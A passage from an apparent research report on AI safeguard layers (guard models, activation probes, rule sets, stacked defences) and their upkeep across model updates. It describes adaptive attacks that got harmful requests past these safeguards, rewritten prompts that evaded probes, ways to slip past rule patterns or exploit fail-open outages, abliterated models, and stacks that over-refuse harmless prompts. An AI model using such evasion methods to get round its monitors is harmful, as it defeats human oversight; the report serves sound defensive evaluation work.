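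Gemma's own activations followed the same pattern. The softer the wording, the less harmful a request appeared along the direction that usually separates harmful from harmless prompts. A monitor that reads this direction therefore underestimates the harm in softly worded requests, as the model does, which probably explains why the probes had larger gaps than most of the text guards.

All seven monitors read only the request, so the experiment does not show how many of the 344 cases a classifier would catch if it also read the answer. The requests were single messages in English. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3 32B.

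#### Repairing the guard by itself

The best reply to Karne's finding is in the last part of the same study. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raised its detection rate from 24% to 98% on unseen indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered. It also made the guard more likely to flag indirect wording in general, including 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

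Fine-tuning also raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the guard flagged from 0.4% to 9.4%, because the guard learned to treat words such as "kill" as signs of harm. A further version, trained on harmless requests containing such words, flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts and caught 88% of the harmful requests.

Engineers found a weakness in a small component, corrected most of it and measured the side effects, all without retraining Gemma. This is the benefit that separation is supposed to offer. But they could find the weakness only by testing the guard together with the model.

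### Testing a whole stack

Karne's requests did not come from an attacker who adapts to the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the harder case of an adaptive attacker, using seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes, a safety instruction and a filter for unlikely text. Their automated attack used information about which defence was in place to search for ways to get 100 harmful requests answered. They repeated the search three times.

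With no safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference, one lowered the rate to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%. Among the other six safeguards, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65.

These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards share a weakness, because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered. Even two runs of the attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Allowing for these differences in difficulty removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore could not tell which safeguards had blind spots in common, and they caution against using such correlations to choose between safeguards.

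They also attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the guard model, the other six together let 57% of attacks through, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. If only the requests that had defeated all six separately had got through, the figure would have been 47%, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

A similar problem occurred with harmless requests. In separate tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, so the next safeguard receives different input than it did when tested separately. In a sample from OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

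All seven safeguards together let 2.3% of attacks through. The guard model alone did nearly as well and refused far fewer harmless prompts, but it was less reliable than this first test suggested. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote each request, got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the attempts. Few companies would deploy this particular stack, and newer models might give quite different numbers.

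Access to activations does not necessarily make a monitor hard to evade. The better probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original form but none of the 300 that the attack had rewritten.

### Layers of different kinds

Two language models may share tendencies that a list of written patterns lacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared a set of 174 rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, with language models acting as judges. Both were tested on actions that AI agents might propose, such as deleting a database. The table shows how often each layer missed the 560 actions it should have stopped.

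| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43, but the second judge still halved the number of dangerous actions that got through. The rules reduced that number by almost 90%, even though they were slightly less accurate than the second judge. Using judges from different companies had no clear advantage.

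This is the best evidence for defenders of layered constraints because it shows that the kind of layer can matter more than its accuracy. Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which made the rule layer more accurate by itself but caught no dangerous action that a group of three judges had let through.

The near-perfect match with independence is based on only seven joint misses, and a formal test could not establish that the failures were independent. The developers had also tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing another. On the third, which covers areas the rules were not written for, such as cloud services, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have stopped. If its failures are independent, a layer that misses half of all cases can be expected to halve the remaining risk at best.

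No attacker took part in Yang's test either. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, then look for a version that also gets past the judge. Not all of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards relied on trained networks. One only counted unusual tokens, but it blocked none of the attacks in their main test, so being different from the other layers added no protection there.

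### Models that anyone can run

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. Every request therefore passes through the developer's computers and any constraint the developer installs there. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine.

The parameters contain only the trained network f, so users can leave out the constraint C, just as they can leave out a separate adapter. Publishing the code for C as well would not change this, because users could delete the line that calls it. An attacker can therefore remove C without having to defeat it, however accurate it is.

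Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. The British and American government institutes for AI testing examined it in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work and that the model helped without objecting. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, starting with access to the network. Moonshot then released the weights. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, points out that none of the guardrails on Moonshot's service apply to copies that people run themselves.

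Building refusals into the weights does not solve this, since users can remove them too. CTC Sentinel reports that "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse, have almost no guardrails.

#### Removing the skill instead

Moonshot tried to make the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, itself less capable of cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from training before the open release. Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

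| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

This measure changes f rather than C, so every downloaded copy has it and there is no separate component to delete. But the effect was small. The released model failed about twice as many tasks as the version without the removal (19% instead of 9.5%), yet it solved more than twice as many as K3. Much of the hacking ability probably came from general improvement in coding, since finding a flaw and fixing it require similar knowledge.

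The removal may also have come too late to have a larger effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so anything K3 learned about hacking from its original training data probably remained. Someone with the weights and suitable examples could also try to train the missing skill back in.

Removing material from the training data is less flexible than adding a constraint layer. A company can set a filter to let verified security researchers through, or loosen it if it blocks too much. If the model never learned a skill, the company would have to maintain a second version to offer that skill to selected users. And once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall them to correct a mistake.

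Defenders of constraint layers can reasonably reply that the layers were never meant to control people who run a model on their own computers. A hospital that downloads K3.1 Pro can add its own dose limits and guard models, which patients using the hospital's app cannot remove. For those patients, the model is effectively closed, although its weights are public. These safeguards protect against mistakes by the model and misuse by the app's users, but not against someone who downloads the same weights to attack the hospital's network.

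## Maintaining constraints as models and rules change

A clinic that lowers the dose limit in its software from 40 mg to 30 mg can restore the old limit if the change causes problems, and its records will show who changed what and when. If the clinic instead retrained a model to follow the new limit, it would have to retest everything else the model does, because training can alter behaviour unrelated to doses.

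A dose limit fits the usual argument that an added layer is easier to maintain than a retrained model, because it uses only a number from the model. Other layers depend on the model's activations, on the traffic that engineers used to set a threshold, or on the names of particular tools, and they can fail when any of these changes.

### Probes and thresholds after an update

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, then applied 12 kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example it should flag above a random one it should not. Quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 5 points or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with adapters lowered it that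 much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information failed most often.

The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes trained on them regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labelled examples. Engineers run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and feed the mapped activations to the old probe. In all 111 failing cases, this regained at least half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 70%. The operator has to keep the old model, or its stored activations, long enough to fit the map.

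AUC measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold, so it can stay high even when a deployed probe misclassifies many prompts. Suppose a probe flags scores of 3 or more, and an update adds 1 to every score. The ranking stays the same, but a harmless prompt that scored 2.5 now scores 3.5, and the software blocks it.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. Afterwards, that rate had at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one, although AUC never moved by more than 0.6 points. When Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A later update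 of the chat version had the opposite effect, reducing detection of harmful prompts from 73.8% to 36.5%. Such a drop in detection could go unnoticed for months, whereas users would soon complain about harmless prompts being flagged.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. This requires only the saved prompts and the new model, with no new labels. One version of a map like Duan's, used by itself, left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, so an operator who realigns a probe should also reset its threshold.

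Operators can instead reset a threshold on live traffic by choosing the value that flags the same share of requests as before, but this method fails when the traffic changes. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 5% of the total, they use up most of the permitted flags, which pushes the threshold up. In Shire and Kim's tests of this situation, the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

A written rule can stop working when a developer renames a tool. If a rule applies to a tool called "transfer" and the tool becomes "send_payment", the rule no longer runs, and nobody gets an error message. A system that denies every request unless a rule permits it, as Cedar does, would block the renamed tool, and someone would soon notice.

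### Correction cascades

Layers that compensate for a model's faults can make the model harder to improve. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), describes how a team that needs slightly different answers from an existing model can train a second model to correct the first one's output. The second model then depends on the first one's particular errors. If the team stacks several corrections, it can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

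Suppose a model rates the severity of acne 2 points too low on a ten-point scale, and a clinic adds a layer that adds 2 to every score. If the developer then fixes the model and the clinic's layer stays in place, a patient whose true score is 5 gets a 7, and the software sends them to a doctor unnecessarily. The clinic has to remove its correction at the same time as it installs the new model. Anyone else who has built on the corrected scores has to do the same.

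The safety prompt that Si and colleagues tested is partly a correction of this kind. It helped Mistral 7B, but its main effect on the more cautious Llama 2 7B was to make it refuse harmless prompts. An operator who switched from Mistral to Llama 2 and kept the prompt would have made the new model nearly unusable.

A new base model that answers fewer harmful requests can still let more of them past the whole system. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and its guard misses 10% of those, so 1% get through both. The next version answers only 5%, but these are softly worded requests, and the guard misses half of them, so 2.5% get through. Karne's results make this plausible, since every monitor in that study did worse on the requests that the model answered.

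A dose limit does not have this problem because it isn't based on the model's mistakes. For layers that do correct mistakes, Sculley and colleagues suggest training the original model to make the correction itself or building a separate model. Both options require more training, which the added layer was meant to avoid.

### One model update, traced through a stack

Suppose a company runs a medical assistant on an open-weight model, and the developer releases a new version. The company has added seven things to the old version.

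| Added part | What the update can change | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | How strongly the model follows it | Retest refusals and over-refusals |
| Steering vector or adapter | The activations or weights it was made for | Recompute or retrain it, then choose its strength again |
| Probe | The activations it reads | Refit or realign it, then reset its threshold |
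| Token mask | The vocabulary | Rebuild it, then retest accuracy |
| Guard model that reads text | The answers it has to judge | Keep its parameters, recheck its threshold |
| Rules on tools | How the model calls tools | Rerun a test case for each rule |
| Dose limit | The format in which the model writes doses | Rerun the tests |

The company has to do this work in order because steering changes the activations that a probe in a later layer reads. Engineers need to settle the steering vector's strength first, then fit the probe, set its threshold, and test the assembled stack. That final test is necessary because safeguards can behave differently in combination, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

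An update may also change a model's vocabulary or chat format as well as its parameters. One update that Shire and Kim examined enlarged Mistral's vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens, so an old token mask would have no entries for the new tokens. Another added a block of default system text to Llama's chat format.

If the company used a hosted model instead, it probably could not access activations, so it would have no vector, adapter or probe to refit. But it might not be able to choose when to update, and the work would start the day the developer switched versions.

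*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) explored reducing maintenance work by moving probes to a new model using only unlabelled text. It found that simple "mean-shift" probes transferred best, but only partially.

### Safeguards that developers had to adjust

Several companies have revised deployed safeguards since 2025, often because they blocked too much. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still sometimes flagged ordinary content. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it had cut these false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the filters, and by half since it released Claude Opus 4 in May. When the filters interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with an older, less capable model.

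The problem later returned in biology with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked because the company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company spent "several weeks" rewriting the classifier's list of restricted and permitted content, consulting experts, generating new training data, and retraining and testing the classifier. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

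This case supports the argument for separate layers, although less strongly than the dose limit does. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Releasing it with a crude classifier let people with no interest in biology use the model immediately, and the company could narrow the restriction later without retraining Fable 5. But the change took weeks rather than hours because the layer was a trained network. The 85% figure also covers only blocked requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not publish how often it missed them.

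OpenAI has done similar work in cybersecurity. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced new safeguards along with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable cybersecurity model at the time. Software reroutes suspicious requests, and developers who verify their identity can keep using the model's full capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate work and that the company is still calibrating its classifiers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI applied its extra cyber and biology checks only to certain models, so a customer's safeguards may change when they switch models.

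### Rules that pile up

Adding a rule takes little effort, and deleting one feels risky, so lists of rules tend to grow. Any two rules may conflict. EndoGov's 12 rules form 66 pairs, which a person can check in an afternoon, but the 174 patterns in Yang's test form 15,051 pairs.

Sculley and colleagues describe the same growth in settings and in old, unused branches of code. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. They recommend reviewing every change to a system's settings, making it easy to compare two versions, and detecting settings that no longer do anything.

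A safety rule that has not fired for a year may refer to a tool that no longer exists, or it may forbid something rare and disastrous, so engineers can't decide which rules to delete just by counting how often each one fires. They can tell the two kinds apart by writing a test for each rule, using an action that must trigger it, and running all the tests after each change. A rule that still used the payment tool's old name would fail its test at once.

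Laws also add rules. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. Repeating the extraction preserved 98.6% of the rules on average, so software can write much of the first draft. Someone still has to notice when a regulation changes and decide which users the new version covers.

### Guards in other languages

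A guard that works well in English may do much worse in other languages, and you can't tell this from its English score. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guards on conversations that either followed or broke a written policy. They based the conversations on questions from experts in six African countries and translated them into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

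| Guard | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Machine translation may account for some of the losses, though the researchers discarded poor translations. It cannot explain why the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points below the smaller one on the same texts. Both of these guards did better with the policy in English, while DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard did better with a translated one. A company that replaces one guard with another may therefore have to rewrite its policies.

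Training data can close most of the gap between English and other languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages, whose F1 on requests was 89.1 in English and averaged 87.9 in the others. Its developers had to obtain and check data in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes repeating a multilingual test at every major training iteration and treating the gap from English as a warning sign. A company that serves 11 languages and updates its model four times a year would have to run 44 sets of tests a year for a single guard.

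Some judgments also depend on local facts. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes guards for advice to refugees that scored identical English and Farsi policies differently and approved answers they could not verify, such as referrals to charities that might not exist. Giving the guards web search changed the verdict in about 10% of cases. How often a guard searched depended on its language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may get a guard that rarely checks facts, even though its written policy is the same.

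### When a guard is unavailable

A separate guard can crash or respond too slowly while the base model keeps running. The software must then either stop (fail closed) or continue without the check (fail open). For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

That is sensible for an action that could break into a network, but excessive as a rule for every chatbot. In the earlier example of ten million exchanges, one in 100,000 was harmful, so if such a service stops during an outage, it turns away about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. Stopping is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than making 100,000 people wait, which is clearly true of help with a biological weapon but not of an insult.

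This calculation assumes that harmful requests stay rare during the outage. An attacker who discovers that the software fails open can save harmful requests for an outage, or cause one by flooding the guard with long texts. The share of harmful requests would then be highest while the guard is down.

When a guard fails, operators often have options between allowing everything and blocking everything. They can let an agent keep reading files but hold its payments until the guard is working again, or send requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with blocked biology questions. A vehicle needs a backup controller that is already running. Engineers should test any fallback by deliberately switching the guard off, since an untested error path may behave in unintended ways.

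### Retraining a few neurons instead

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, argue that controls at inference add running costs and complicate deployment, and that it is more maintainable to retrain a small part of the model. Their method works as follows:

1. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and train a simple classifier on each layer's feed-forward neurons.
2. They keep the neurons whose activity points most strongly to a harmful prompt.
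3. They group neurons that respond to the same prompts.
4. They freeze everything else and train one shared change for each group, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with helpful answers.
5. They add the changes to the weights.

If w_i stands for the weights of neuron i and u_c for the change shared by its group c, the new weights are

w_i ← w_i + u_c.

The finished model runs at the same speed as before and has no extra component that could fail.

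On ten text models, NeST reduced the jailbreak success rate from 44.5% to 1.1% while training an average of 0.4 million parameters. Retraining all the parameters, 7.6 billion on average, reduced the rate to 1.0%, and training small adapters reduced it to 7.6%. SN-Tune, the neuron-based method that also did badly in Kim and colleagues' tests, raised it to 50.4%. With a different guard model as judge, NeST reduced the rate from 17.0% to 3.9%, so the size of the measured improvement depends on the judge.

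The best evidence for easier upkeep comes from ten models that others had fine-tuned for jobs such as medicine and finance. Behrouzi and colleagues reused the neuron groups found in each original model and trained only the changes to those neurons again. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. A company with twenty fine-tuned versions of one model would have to find the neurons only once, though it would still have to train the changes for each version separately and repeat the search for a new base model.

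Accuracy fell more than the paper's phrase "minor performance changes" suggests. The average dropped from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU and from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, though only from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K. The models refused 0.9% of harmless test prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples. Few of them would sound dangerous, so XSTest would be a fairer test.

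Selective retraining also counts as a model update for any safety layers still in place. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 100 steps on different datasets and checked a frozen probe at many depths. The false-positive rate at the worst depth was 1.4 times its target after training on ordinary instructions and 10.5 times its target after training on safety data. NeST changes far fewer parameters, but it deliberately changes neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and such a probe depends on that distinction. A company that uses both NeST and probes would need to reset the probes after each round of training.

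### When each choice is cheaper

The comparison depends largely on whether the model or the rules change more often. Let m be the number of model updates in a year and r the number of rule changes. If refitting the layers after a model update takes a days of work, and changing a rule in a layer takes b days, the layers need

ma + rb

days a year. If each round of selective retraining and testing takes c days, and both kinds of change require one, retraining needs (m + r)c.

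Suppose a is 10, b is 1 and c is 6. With four model updates and two rule changes, the layers take 42 days and retraining takes 36. With twelve rule changes, the layers take 52 days and retraining takes 96. With these values, layers take less time than retraining once there are at least four rule changes in a year. A stack made only of text guards and written rules has a much smaller a, and may take less time than retraining even if the rules hardly ever change. If the guard is a trained network that takes weeks to revise, as Fable 5's was, b is no longer small, and layers lose most of their advantage.

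Heavy traffic favours retraining, because a guard uses computation on every request and retrained neurons add none. Having many fine-tuned versions of the same model also favours retraining. A layer is cheaper when different users need different rules, since one model with two filters can serve both verified researchers and the public, while retraining would require a second model. A company that cannot change the weights has to use a layer. A clinic with a maximum dose also needs one, because retraining can make the model less likely to prescribe an overdose but cannot guarantee that it never will.
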